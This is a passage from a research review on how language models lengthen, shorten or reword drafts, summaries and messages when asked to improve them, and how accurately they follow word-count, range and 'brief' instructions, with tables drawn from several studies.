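The two studies likely differ in the length of the starting text. Uhler and colleagues started from 76 words. The summaries in *More is More* were probably longer, since they condensed about 500 words with no length limit, but this is a guess without the word counts.

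The soup task is the best evidence that the starting amount matters. Santagata and De Nobili gave each model a list of soup ingredients and asked it to make "any and all changes necessary to improve this soup", in one sentence. The wording of the request stayed the same while the list grew from 5 ingredients to 50. The table shows the percentage of answers that only added ingredients.

| Ingredients at the start | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
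|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 100% | 66.5% |
| 30 | 76.9% | 93.2% | 0% |
| 50 | 27.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

Hardly any answers removed anything when the recipe had 5 ingredients (broth, carrots, peas, garlic, and salt and pepper), but most did when it had 50. At 30 ingredients, Llama always removed something, while 93 percent of Claude's answers still only added. An experimenter who tested Claude with 15 ingredients and Llama with 50 would therefore find that one model always adds and the other always cuts, even though much of the difference came from the number of ingredients.

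Even when the soup already had 50 ingredients, including tofu, mint, pumpkin and radishes, 62 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers suggested adding something, usually alongside a removal. The figure was 89 percent for Claude and 71 percent for Llama. The categories don't show whether the net change was an increase or a decrease, because an answer that removed five ingredients and added one counts as "both".

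There is some evidence that language models shorten short texts when they rewrite them. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research summaries, compared human-written research abstracts with rewrites by a language model. The originals averaged 189 tokens and the rewrites 143, and the length limit in the prompt was too high to explain the difference. The rewrites also varied much less in length, with a standard deviation of 21 tokens, compared with 52 for the originals.

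This would be expected if the model revised each abstract towards the typical length of its own abstracts. Long drafts would then shrink, and short ones would shrink less or grow. The model could lengthen a 76-word summary and shorten a 190-word abstract without any general preference for adding or cutting. This would also explain why Claude and Mistral were fairly evenly split between lengthening and shortening their own summaries, which were already at their usual length. GPT-3.5 Turbo is harder to explain, because it shortened 98 percent of its own summaries, which should also have been at its usual length.

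A proper test, which neither study ran, would have the same model improve 50-, 100-, 200- and 400-word summaries of one article, many times each.

### Does the article explain it?

The other big difference is whether the model could see the source when it edited, as it could in the experiments by Uhler and colleagues. In *More is More*, the editing prompts, as printed, contain the request and the summary but not the article, and each request started with no memory of the earlier one. The model therefore had few facts it could restore, so the easiest way to "improve" the summary was to tighten the wording.

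This explanation fits the overall direction of the results, but not all of them. Mistral lengthened most of its summaries under the same conditions. A model also knows about the Roman Empire without the prompt, though it would know very little about the arrival of one aircraft in Australia. And the absence of the article can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo's share rose from 1.6 to 38.4 percent when only the attribution of the summary changed.

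Differences between the models may account for a good deal of the conflict. No model took part in both summary experiments, so differences between GPT-4o and Claude can't be separated from differences between the two designs. Even within *More is More*, which used the same design for every model, the share lengthened ran from 1.6 to 59.4 percent. The length instructions also differed, since Uhler and colleagues gave a word count and a banned range and Santagata and De Nobili gave neither. The starting length and the missing article are reasonable explanations too, but with so many differences between the experiments, nobody has tested either one separately.

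### Models from 2025 and 2026

The closest test of recent models comes from research on detecting machine-written text. Kazuki Nakajima and Takayuki Mizuno, in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The oldest model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The newest, from the summer of 2026, were three versions of GPT-5.6, Meta's Muse-Glimmer and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

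Of the roughly 92,000 rewrites, 63.7 percent were longer than the originals. The average ratio of rewrite length to original length ranged from 0.90 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (2025) to 1.36 for Qwen3.8. Because the experiment used thousands of different texts instead of one, these figures are much less likely to be skewed by an unusual draft.

The prompt asked each model to reduce the abstract to bullet points and then "expand" them into a new abstract of no more than 250 words, not to improve the original. The second step thus asked for more text but limited its length, and the model worked from its own notes instead of the original. Even so, a third of the rewrites were no longer than the originals, which may be because information or wording was lost at the bullet-point stage or because the cap limited their length.

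The results are more useful for comparing models, since all 23 got the same prompts. They don't suggest that newer models simply add more, because although Qwen3.8, from August 2026, had the highest mean ratio, the 2023 version of GPT-4 had the highest median, at 1.28. In a sample of 40 abstracts that two readers checked closely, GPT-5 lengthened 21 and Llama 4 Maverick lengthened 7. One model had an average ratio of 0.90 and another had 1.36, so a result for GPT-4o is a poor guide to what another model will do, even with the same draft and prompt.

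The two readers also noted that some rewrites explained things the original took for granted, for example by calling the hippocampus "a brain region critical for learning and memory", and that others ended with a new claim about the importance of the work. They noted that specific details had disappeared too. Across the 23 models, rewrites kept an average of between 75 and 90 percent of an abstract's numbers. A longer abstract may therefore contain less of what the researchers reported.

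Nakajima and Mizuno also ran a prompt much closer to the summary experiments. They had all 23 models rewrite 500 of the abstracts with the request "Improve the clarity and coherence of my writing", again with a limit of 250 words. They used these roughly 11,500 rewrites to check their detectors and report how many the detectors caught, but not how long the rewrites were. Counting the words would show how often models from 2026 lengthen a short text when asked to improve it.

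## What models do to essays and other real drafts

People are more likely to ask a chatbot to improve their own essays, emails and comments than a 76-word news summary. On drafts like these, models sometimes cut a quarter of the text and sometimes lengthen it by half, depending on the draft's length and what the prompt asks for. They also tend to replace far more of the text than the change in length suggests.

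### Long arguments shrink and very short ones grow

Huber and Niklaus asked six models to improve argumentative texts from three collections. The first, ArgRewrite, contains three successive drafts of each of the 86 student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used as a human baseline, and the models received each draft separately. The second has 402 student essays. The third, Microtexts, has 89 arguments of about four sentences each, in English and German.

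The two smallest models produced barely legible text, so Huber and Niklaus left them out. That left two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, OLMo 7B and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that Nvidia had trained further. The detailed results are for Llama 3.1. Its prompt included the topic, the instruction "Your task is to improve it" and three examples of revisions. It did not mention length.

| Drafts | Original length (characters) | Llama 3.1's revision | Change |
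|---|---|---|---|
| ArgRewrite, first drafts | 3,128 | 2,348 | −25% |
| ArgRewrite, second drafts | 3,464 | 2,512 | −27% |
| ArgRewrite, third drafts | 4,075 | 2,551 | −37% |
| Other student essays | 1,920 | 1,830 | −5% |
| Microtexts | 472 | 662 | +40% |

Across all four models and all the collections, the average length fell from 2,116 to 1,779 characters, or 16 percent.

These figures measure characters, not words. Llama 3.1 raised the average word length by 18 to 26 percent, which suggests that the number of words fell further than the number of characters. The evidence is mixed for the 402 student essays, because the count of words with one to three syllables rose by 8 percent. The safest conclusion is that those essays stayed about the same length.

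Llama 3.1 cut the students' first drafts by a quarter, while the students themselves made their essays longer. After an expert commented on their first drafts, they wrote second drafts that were 11 percent longer on average, and their third drafts were another 18 percent longer. The comparison isn't quite fair because Llama 3.1 didn't see the expert's comments, which may have asked for more evidence or explanation. Still, the result is the reverse of what happened with a short summary, which GPT-4o lengthened more often than people did.

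Llama 3.1 shortened the essays mainly by merging sentences. The table shows the average number of each operation per text.

| Drafts | Sentences in the original | Merges | Copied or rephrased | Fusions | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgRewrite, first drafts | 25.4 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| ArgRewrite, second drafts | 28.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ArgRewrite, third drafts | 32.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
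| Other student essays | 16.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Microtexts | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

On the first drafts, merges outnumbered added and deleted sentences combined by about seven to one, but the model could still have cut a good deal of material while merging. A first draft had about 25 sentences and only 5.5 merges, so a typical merge must have combined three or four sentences unless splits, which the table leaves out, were very common. A program that matches sentences by meaning can match four original sentences to one new sentence even if the new one keeps only their gist.

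Huber and Niklaus conclude that the models "eliminate fluff". Their evidence is a blind comparison in which they were the two reviewers. They preferred the revision 79 percent of the time but agreed with each other on only 66 percent of the texts. A program that labels the role of each sentence also found about five fewer premises (reasons given for a claim) in the revised first drafts and nine fewer in the revised third drafts. The drop doesn't prove that reasons were lost, because merging two into one sentence also lowers the count. But reasons aren't fluff, so a student whose essay shows such a drop should check that they are still there. The model also made up references in some essays that already contained references.

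The examples in the prompt are unlikely to be the main cause of the shortening. Each of the three examples showed five sentences from a student's first draft next to the revised versions. Students' revisions were longer than their drafts on average, so a model that copied the direction of the change would probably have added text. Such short examples might have encouraged short outputs, but Llama 3.1's revisions of the ArgRewrite essays averaged well over 2,000 characters, several times the length of an example.

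Huber and Niklaus also tried other ways of prompting. In one, they asked the model to keep the length similar, and in another they started from a pool of requests that included "Make the next argument not suck". Their tables give lengths only for the three-example prompt, so we can't tell from them how much the examples affected length.

### Do models have a preferred length?

The summary experiments suggested that a model might revise a text towards the length it would normally write. ArgRewrite is a good test of this because the same students wrote about the same topic at three lengths.

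Llama 3.1's revisions varied much less in length than the students' drafts. The students' third drafts were on average 947 characters longer than their first drafts, but the model's revisions of those drafts differed by only 203 characters. The third drafts were 611 characters longer than the second drafts, while the model's revisions of the third drafts were 39 characters longer than its revisions of the second.

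But Llama 3.1 clearly did not aim for the same length every time. Its revisions averaged 662 characters for Microtexts and 2,551 for the longer third drafts. Across the four models, the correlation between original and revised length was 0.84 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The results fit better with the idea that the model moves a draft only part of the way towards its usual length. A straight line between the results for Microtexts and the 402 essays suggests that drafts of around 1,450 characters, or about 240 words, would stay the same length. This estimate is rough because the two collections differ in much more than length.

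A model with no preferred length could also shorten long essays and lengthen very short arguments, because long essays have more to cut and very short arguments have more gaps to fill. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give the model long drafts with nothing unnecessary in them and short drafts that are already complete. If it still shortened the long drafts and lengthened the short ones, excess material and gaps couldn't explain the changes.

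Huber and Niklaus also measured how the number of each type of change correlated with the draft's original length. The correlation was 0.64 for merges, 0.27 for deletions and 0.04 for added sentences. This is partly automatic, because a longer text has more sentences to merge. The near-zero correlation for additions suggests that the models didn't lengthen short arguments by writing new sentences, which should have made it clearly negative. Llama 3.1 added a sentence to only about one Microtext in twenty. The texts grew because their sentences had 30 percent more words on average.

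Results for even shorter texts are evidence against a general preferred length. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026), four small open-weight models rewrote tweets, requests, online comments and reactions to news stories. Most of these messages were 4 to 80 words long. The main prompt was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." The median length ratio was 1.00 for three of Alibaba's Qwen models and 1.12 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. A model that tended strongly towards 240 words would have lengthened nearly all of the messages.

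The request may explain the difference. A model told to "improve this argument" can rewrite the whole text, so its usual length for an argument can influence the result, but it has much less freedom when asked to polish a message and keep its meaning. If so, a model's usual length for a given kind of text matters mainly when it writes the text afresh. This is a reasonable guess, but it needs a direct test because the studies also used different models.

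### How much of the draft survives

Llama 3.1 edited the 402 student essays substantially, though their length hardly changed. Huber and Niklaus also measured the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn each draft into its revision. For those essays it averaged 1,287, or about 67 percent of the original length, while the net change was only 89 characters. The number of edits was about 65 percent of the original length for the ArgRewrite essays and about 86 percent for Microtexts.

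A model can replace a message while barely changing its length, as one of Chen and Chen's examples shows. A commenter had written "some drunk moron will start another one soon", which the small Llama model polished into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The model kept only the word "another", cutting seven words and adding nine, so the gross change is 16 words but the net change is +2.

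The table compares the share of original tokens that disappeared with the median length ratio for two of Chen and Chen's models and four requests.

| Request | Qwen3-14B: tokens replaced or removed | Qwen3-14B: length ratio | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens replaced or removed | Llama-3.1-8B: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation | 3% | 1.00 | 6% | 1.03 |
| Polish, keeping the meaning | 10% | 1.00 | 36% | 1.12 |
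| Polish, keeping the exact tone | 2% | 1.00 | 37% | 1.35 |
| Make it sound more professional | 29% | 1.05 | 63% | 1.51 |

Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B mostly replaced text when revising messages. Qwen3-14B replaced or removed 29 percent of the tokens when asked for a more professional message, but the typical message grew by only 5 percent. Qwen2.5-7B changed a quarter of the tokens when asked to polish a message and left the median length unchanged.

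Llama-3.1-8B replaced a lot of text and, when asked to make messages more professional, lengthened them by half. Asking it to keep the writer's exact tone produced longer messages than simply asking it to polish them. Qwen3-14B changed almost nothing when given the same request.

Although its output was longer, Llama-3.1-8B made some cuts that a style guide might recommend. When polishing, it removed all intensifiers (words such as "very") from 65 percent of the messages that contained them, all exclamation marks from 71 percent, all repeated punctuation from 84 percent and all profanity from 82 percent. Qwen3-14B removed profanity from only 26 percent of the messages that contained it and exclamation marks from only 8 percent.

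Replacing words doesn't necessarily lose what they conveyed. Chen and Chen had a program translate the messages into German and back, which replaced or removed 21 percent of the tokens but left the median length at 0.98 of the original. They used another program, trained on human ratings, to judge how hostile the messages were. After translation, its scores kept 92 percent of their original correlation with the human ratings, compared with only 42 percent after polishing by Llama-3.1-8B. The polisher rewrote somewhat more heavily, but that alone can't explain so large a difference, which suggests that it specifically removed the words that showed how angry the writer was. This may suit someone emailing their boss, but it makes abuse harder for a moderator to detect.

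### Wikipedia editors and GPT-4

A model's rewrite can look professional and still differ from an experienced editor's, even when both have the same narrow task. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) took 200 passages that Wikipedia editors had rewritten because they were biased. They gave the original passages to an early 2024 version of GPT-4, along with rules based on Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Half the time, GPT-4 rewrote the passage directly. Otherwise, it first wrote a paragraph criticising the passage, then used that criticism to rewrite it. The researchers also tested each method with an added instruction to change as few words as possible.

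With all four prompt versions pooled, GPT-4 added 8.0 words and removed 5.8, while the Wikipedia editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4, not counting very common words such as "the" and "of". Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models neutralise by adding and people by removing. But the results for the separate prompts, which can be worked out from their regression table, show a different pattern.

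| Who edited | Added | Removed | Gross change | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4, direct, few words | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4, direct | 5.1 | 5.4 | 10.5 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, criticism first, few words | 6.8 | 6.1 | 12.9 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4, criticism first | 17.5 | 8.4 | 25.9 | +9.0 |

When GPT-4 rewrote the passages directly, it removed slightly more than it added, as the editors did. The pooled result comes mostly from the last row, where the model criticised the passage first and had no instruction to limit its changes. GPT-4 changed more words than the editors under every prompt, and even the most cautious version changed over 60 percent more.

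GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that the editors removed, but only 37 percent of its removals matched theirs. In one case, a Wikipedia editor replaced "Unfortunately" with "Nowadays" at the start of a sentence about a language in Java. GPT-4 also removed "Unfortunately", but it rewrote the explanation of why few people used the language as well. In another, GPT-4 changed the description of a photographer from "noted" to "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is longer and no more neutral.

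Two of the researchers checked 48 of GPT-4's rewrites and found unnecessary additions in 14 and unnecessary removals in 3. The most common additions were hedges and attempts to present both sides. In a passage about software, for example, GPT-4 added a warning to check the documentation. The researchers found no invented facts.

In a separate test, 147 people judged GPT-4's version more neutral than the editor's about 70 percent of the time. They also found it more fluent in 65 percent of comparisons when GPT-4 rewrote the passage directly, and in 57 percent when it criticised the passage first. These participants were not Wikipedia editors, and GPT-4's grammar fixes may have influenced them. Their preference is a reason not to assume that the editors' smaller changes are better, although someone still has to check everything the model changed.

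### Revising the same essays under different instructions

Unlike Huber and Niklaus, Abdulhai and colleagues gave the models the expert's comments along with the ArgRewrite essays. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku worked from the first drafts under five instructions. Three were to revise the essay, to revise it for grammar, and to rewrite it at a similar word count. The other two called for more text: to finish an essay from its first paragraph, and to expand on the ideas "with more detail and depth".

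The paper compares vocabulary, grammar and meaning but has no table of lengths. It prints some essays in full, so readers can count their words. One begins with a car accident involving friends of the student's roommate.

| Version | Words | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Student's first draft | 408 | |
| Student's own revision | 551 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5 mini, "Revise the essay" | 520 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5 mini, revise for grammar | 340 | 0.83 |
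| GPT-5 mini, rewrite at a similar word count | 318 | 0.78 |

GPT-5 mini lengthened the essay when asked to revise it, but by less than the student did. When asked to keep the word count similar, it cut the essay by more than a fifth. One essay, chosen to illustrate a style of writing, can't show what the model usually does, but it does show that a small change to the instruction can switch the model from lengthening a draft to shortening it. Llama 3.1, which didn't have the expert's comments, shortened these first drafts by an average of a quarter. The comments may have encouraged GPT-5 mini to add text, as they probably did with the student.

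The vocabulary results cover all 86 essays. General revisions by GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high for vocabulary change as the students' 0.2 to 0.3, and many scored above 0.7. The models still changed much of the wording when asked to keep the word count similar, with average scores of 0.57 for Claude Haiku, 0.58 for Gemini and 0.62 for GPT-5 mini.

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the similar-length condition as "minimal edits" that make only necessary corrections, and treat the large changes as evidence that models can't edit lightly. But the prompt they list for it is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which doesn't include an instruction to edit lightly. A model that replaced most of the wording still followed the prompt, so the result is weak evidence that models ignore requests for small changes.

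The grammar condition is a better test of whether models limit their edits, and here the expert's comments seem to have led to larger changes in meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far each essay's meaning shifted, using a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. For grammar edits without the comments, the average shift was 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. With the comments, it was about three times as large, at 0.033 and 0.042. The comments often asked for changes to the argument, which conflicted with the request to edit only grammar. Leaving other feedback out of the prompt would probably help someone who wants only grammar corrections.

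Even small edits can damage an argument, however. One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and still concluded that America was not ready. The edit barely changed the word count, but it reversed the student's reason and left the conclusion without support.

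The three models replaced similar kinds of words. In general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 percent. Students usually changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5 percent. The models used "I" and "my" less, and often removed personal stories too. GPT-5 mini kept the story in all three of its revisions of the essay about the accident, but its general revision changed the slippery road to an icy one and blamed the crash partly on impaired judgment, which the student had never said.

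Together with the polishing and Wikipedia results, these figures support the idea that models usually change a draft more by replacing words than by adding them. Length can still change substantially. Llama 3.1 cut the longest essays by over a third, and Llama-3.1-8B lengthened messages by half when asked to make them sound professional, though in both cases the models also replaced much of the wording.

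### Asking for improvement again and again

People often paste a revision back into the chat and ask for another. If a model moves texts towards the length it usually writes, the first round should change the length most and later rounds less. If it instead adds something whenever someone asks for an improvement, the text should keep growing.

The students' essays followed the second pattern, at least for two rounds, growing by 11 percent and then by 18 percent. In the summary experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude mostly shortened summaries they had written themselves. This is evidence against a rule that models add text in every round, but one round of revising their own text is too few to show where the length would settle.

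Many methods for repeated revision have the model criticise a text before rewriting it, as GPT-4 did in half of the Wikipedia trials. Its rewrites averaged 47 words after criticism and 29 without. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the direct prompt always asked for minimal changes, while the prompt used after criticism did so only in its "few words" version. When both prompts asked for few changes, the averages were 30 words with criticism and 28 without. GPT-4 still changed about twice as many words after criticism, so criticism seems to have led to more rewriting even when it hardly affected length.

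Criticism also makes it harder to decide when to stop revising. The prompt assumed that the passage broke the neutrality policy and told GPT-4 to identify the specific ways it did so. In a separate test, where GPT-4 could answer that a passage was neutral, it still called 40 percent of the neutral passages biased. A model that finds faults in acceptable text will have something to fix in every round, and each fix gives it another chance to add a qualification or explanation.

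In one conversation published by Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, a study participant writing with GPT-4o mini asked for suggestions on an essay about money and happiness, revised it, and then asked, "Is this good to go?" The model called the essay much improved but suggested more transitional phrases and a stronger conclusion. Its proposed changes included "it is important to recognise that", six words that add no information, and the participant put the phrase in the final essay.

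## How summary length follows instructions

The obvious way to stop a model from lengthening a text is to specify a length. Researchers have tested this mostly on summaries, since the same document can be summarized in ten words or a thousand. In most of these tests the model writes a new summary instead of revising an old one, so the results apply only roughly to revision, but they show which kinds of length request models follow closely and which they barely follow.

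### Length when the request doesn't mention it

A model stops writing when it picks a special token that marks the end of its output. The probability of that token at each step depends on the request and on what the model has written so far. A model tends to end a summary about where similar texts in its training ended, so the default length comes largely from training. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, traced length to the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. By scaling particular values inside the model, they changed the length of its output without making it less informative, so length seems to be partly separate from content.

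Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, measured how long the summaries from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 were when the prompt specified no length. They gave the model video transcripts that ran from a few hundred words to over ten thousand, shortening those that exceeded its input limit. The summaries averaged 162 words with a standard deviation of 59, so they varied far less in length than the transcripts did.

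People seem to adapt the length of a summary to the document more than models do. *Gavel* (2026) compared model and human summaries of legal cases. On the shorter cases, GPT-5 often wrote over 900 words, far more than the humans did. On the longest cases, every model wrote much less than the humans. A model can therefore look wordy or terse compared with people, depending on which documents the researcher picks.

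*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models) on collections of novels, research papers, news, recorded talks and EU laws. Human summaries were shorter relative to the source than the models' in all five collections. The models received a detailed prompt for each collection, so they might behave differently when someone just types "summarise this". In a smaller test on 120 documents, readers found the human summary more informative in 71 percent of comparisons, and they split almost evenly on which was more concise.

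*An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) also found that most models wrote longer summaries than people did, on collections where human summaries averaged between 22 and 220 words. But a 22-word average reflects how long the writers of that collection intended their summaries to be. A model that isn't told the intended length can't be expected to match it, so writing more is weak evidence of verbosity.

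### Exact word counts

The strictest length score counts only the outputs with exactly the requested number of words. A looser score counts any output within 10 percent of the target. Researchers also report how many words outputs miss the target by on average, whether they are too long or too short.

The most recent test of exact counts used answers much shorter than a typical summary. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to answer 100 simple requests in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They excluded two Gemini models whose saved answers were suspiciously short. The other 11 gave the exact count 49.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 82 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off 63 percent, and Mistral Small 25 percent. Most misses were off by only a word or two.

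The phrasing of the request affected accuracy. Nine of the models got 55 percent right with "Answer using exactly N words" but only 37 percent when the number came at the end of a longer sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 81 to 36 percent. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" brought the 11-model average down to 29 percent, although human readers nearly always understood it as the same request. This may be relevant to GPT-4o's failure to leave the banned word range in the summary experiments. But negative wording can't be the whole problem, because "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain request.

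The most detailed evidence on summaries of ordinary length comes from older, smaller models. Retkowski and Waibel asked for summaries of 50, 100, 150 or 200 words. The table gives the average length of Llama 3's summaries and, for three models, the share of summaries within 10 percent of the target.

| Target (words) | Llama 3: average length | Llama 3: within 10% | Llama 3.1: within 10% | Mistral Nemo: within 10% |
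|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.6 | 79.7% | 91.7% | 14.5% |
| 100 | 97.9 | 84.0% | 96.2% | 29.8% |
| 150 | 136.9 | 55.6% | 86.7% | 34.1% |
| 200 | 169.8 | 26.8% | 67.2% | 28.1% |

Llama 3 matched the requested length up to about 100 words, then fell further short as the targets grew. When asked for 200 words, it wrote 170, only slightly more than its default of 162. Mistral Nemo and two other models from outside the Llama family tended to overshoot short targets but also began to fall short beyond about 125 words. Retkowski and Waibel mention an earlier team that had to ask for 25 words to get 50-word summaries.

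*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern over a much wider range. It tested 26 models on targets from 16 to 8,192 words in English, and the same numbers of characters in Chinese. Models overshot short targets and undershot long ones. GPT-4o missed by 31 percent on average, and o3-mini, the best of the group, by 13 percent.

LIFEBench scores each text out of 100 according to how closely its length matches the target. If d is the output length minus the target, divided by the target, the score is 100 × e^(5d) for a text that is too short and 100 × e^(−2d) for one that is too long. A text 10 percent short scores 61, and one 10 percent over scores 82. Zhang and colleagues penalized long texts less because they reasoned that a user can delete surplus words. On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60.

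Nineteen of the 26 models scored lowest on summaries. The documents to be summarized had 10,000 to 15,000 words, and a separate test suggested that long inputs were part of the problem. Retkowski and Waibel found that input length hardly mattered for most models, but Llama 3 never received more than about 7,000 tokens. The two results are compatible if input length starts to matter only with longer documents.

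These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better, but overshooting short targets hasn't disappeared. *Not too long do read* (2025) tested very short summaries of scientific papers, and every model except Google's Gemma 3 wrote well over the intended length. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) describes trouble keeping summaries by GPT-5 and its two smaller versions within a token limit, which models find harder to follow than a word limit. But with targets of 5 to 12 words, the models that Zhan and colleagues tested fell short more often than they ran over.

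### Ranges and maximums

Models can hit a range of word counts much more easily than an exact number. When Zhan and colleagues asked six of their models for 8 to 12 words on the same 100 tasks, 89 percent of answers were within the range, compared with an average of 47 percent for those models on exact counts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 58 percent on exact counts to 100 percent on the range, so most of its exact-count failures must have been near misses.

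Asking for a word range doesn't solve the problem of controlling length in long summaries. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) used word ranges to request summaries about 30 percent as long as the source. Models controlled length less well as the source and the requested range grew, and some repeated sentences or entire paragraphs to fill the space.

Whether models stay within a maximum length depends mostly on how tight the limit is. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, collected answers to general requests from three leading models and set the limit at the length of the shortest answer. They then asked each model to answer in that many words or fewer. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49 percent of the time, GPT-4o 39 percent and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 only 10 percent. On LIFEBench, by contrast, 19 of 26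 models scored above 90 for "at most" instructions, but many of its limits were generous, such as "at most 8,192 words", which a 300-word answer satisfies.

Minimum lengths are less reliable than maximums. GPT-4o scored 97 on LIFEBench for "at most" instructions but 73 for "at least". *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) presents machine-derived rules for writing prompts, which also favour low, exact word counts such as 10, 25 or 50 over minimums.

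### Sentences, bullet points and proportions

Models are very good at writing the requested number of sentences or bullet points, at least when the number is small. When asked for one sentence, Llama 3 wrote exactly one 99 percent of the time, and when asked for eight, it wrote eight 85 percent of the time. It produced the right number of bullet points in at least 98.8 percent of summaries.

Asking for a number of sentences doesn't set the number of words, because a sentence can be any length. Llama 3's one-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, while the sentences in its eight-sentence summaries averaged 22. Its three-bullet summaries averaged 155 words, almost as many as when the prompt didn't specify a length. Someone who asks for three bullet points to make a text shorter may only change its formatting.

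Character limits worked badly. When asked for a summary of 150 characters, Llama 3 wrote 269 on average. Retkowski and Waibel then converted the target into words. Llama 3's words averaged about 6.3 characters, including spaces and punctuation, so they asked for 24 words. This raised the share of summaries within 10 percent of 150 characters from 7 to 52 percent.

Models follow proportions only loosely. In *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo example summaries with a particular ratio of summary length to source length.

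| Ratio in the examples | GPT-4 Turbo's summaries | Llama 2's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 37% |
| 50% | 48% | 44% |
| 70% | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 74% | 66% |

Both models cut too little when the examples were short and too much when they were long. An explicit request for "30 percent" might work better than examples, but the model would still have to judge the length of both the source and its own output. It is therefore safer to calculate the target first and ask for 120 words instead of a tenth of a 1,200-word report. For longer documents, *LCFO* (2024) provides human summaries at 20, 10 and 5 percent of the source length, which researchers can use as a reference.

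### "Brief" and similar words

Words such as "brief" change the length of a summary in the intended direction, but not by much. When Retkowski and Waibel put one of these words in the prompt, Llama 3's summaries averaged the following lengths.

| Word in the prompt | Average length (words) |
|---|---|
| short | 127 |
| concise | 133 |
| brief | 136 |
| none | 162 |
| comprehensive | 273 |
| long | 343 |

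Asking for a "brief" summary cut the default length by 16 percent, while asking for a "long" one more than doubled it. The brief summaries varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 50 words, so many were longer than a typical summary with no length instruction. The model averaged 50 words when asked for one sentence, so it could clearly have written less. It apparently treated "brief" as a little shorter than usual, which is of limited use to someone who wants half the length.

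### Why exact counts are hard

A model writes in tokens, which don't match words one to one. Llama 3 used about 1.28 tokens per word in its 50-word summaries and 1.21 in its 200-word ones, because the longer summaries used slightly simpler vocabulary. A model therefore can't reach 100 words by writing a fixed number of tokens. Models are even worse at meeting a length target given in tokens. Llama 3 averaged 136 tokens when asked for 50. A likely reason is that people often state lengths in words but hardly ever in tokens, so the training text contains few examples to learn from.

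The second difficulty is that ordinary text contains no running word count. A person can check a word processor's counter, but a model has only the words themselves. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, point out that attention has no built-in way to add one each time a word appears. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked three small models to estimate the length of summaries they had just written. The estimates were accurate for short texts and got steadily worse for longer ones. In LIFEBench, one model reported the number of words in the request, regardless of how much it had written.

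Models do some internal tracking of length, however. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examined a model writing sentences of a requested length and found three attention heads (small units within an attention layer) that respond to the distance left to the target. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end. Their combined output peaks just before the target length. A mechanism like this could explain why models come within a word or two of the requested length on very short answers. The errors in longer texts suggest that it doesn't work well over a few hundred words.

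Even a model that counted words perfectly would have to plan its ending to hit a target length. Suppose it finishes a sentence at word 92 of a 100-word summary. It can stop 8 words short, add a very short sentence, or write an ordinary one and overshoot. Llama 3's sentences averaged about 20 words at this length. If it always stopped at the sentence ending nearest to the target, it would miss by 5 words on average. It missed by an average of 6, so sentence endings could account for most of the error. At 200 words it missed by 33, far more than sentence endings could explain.

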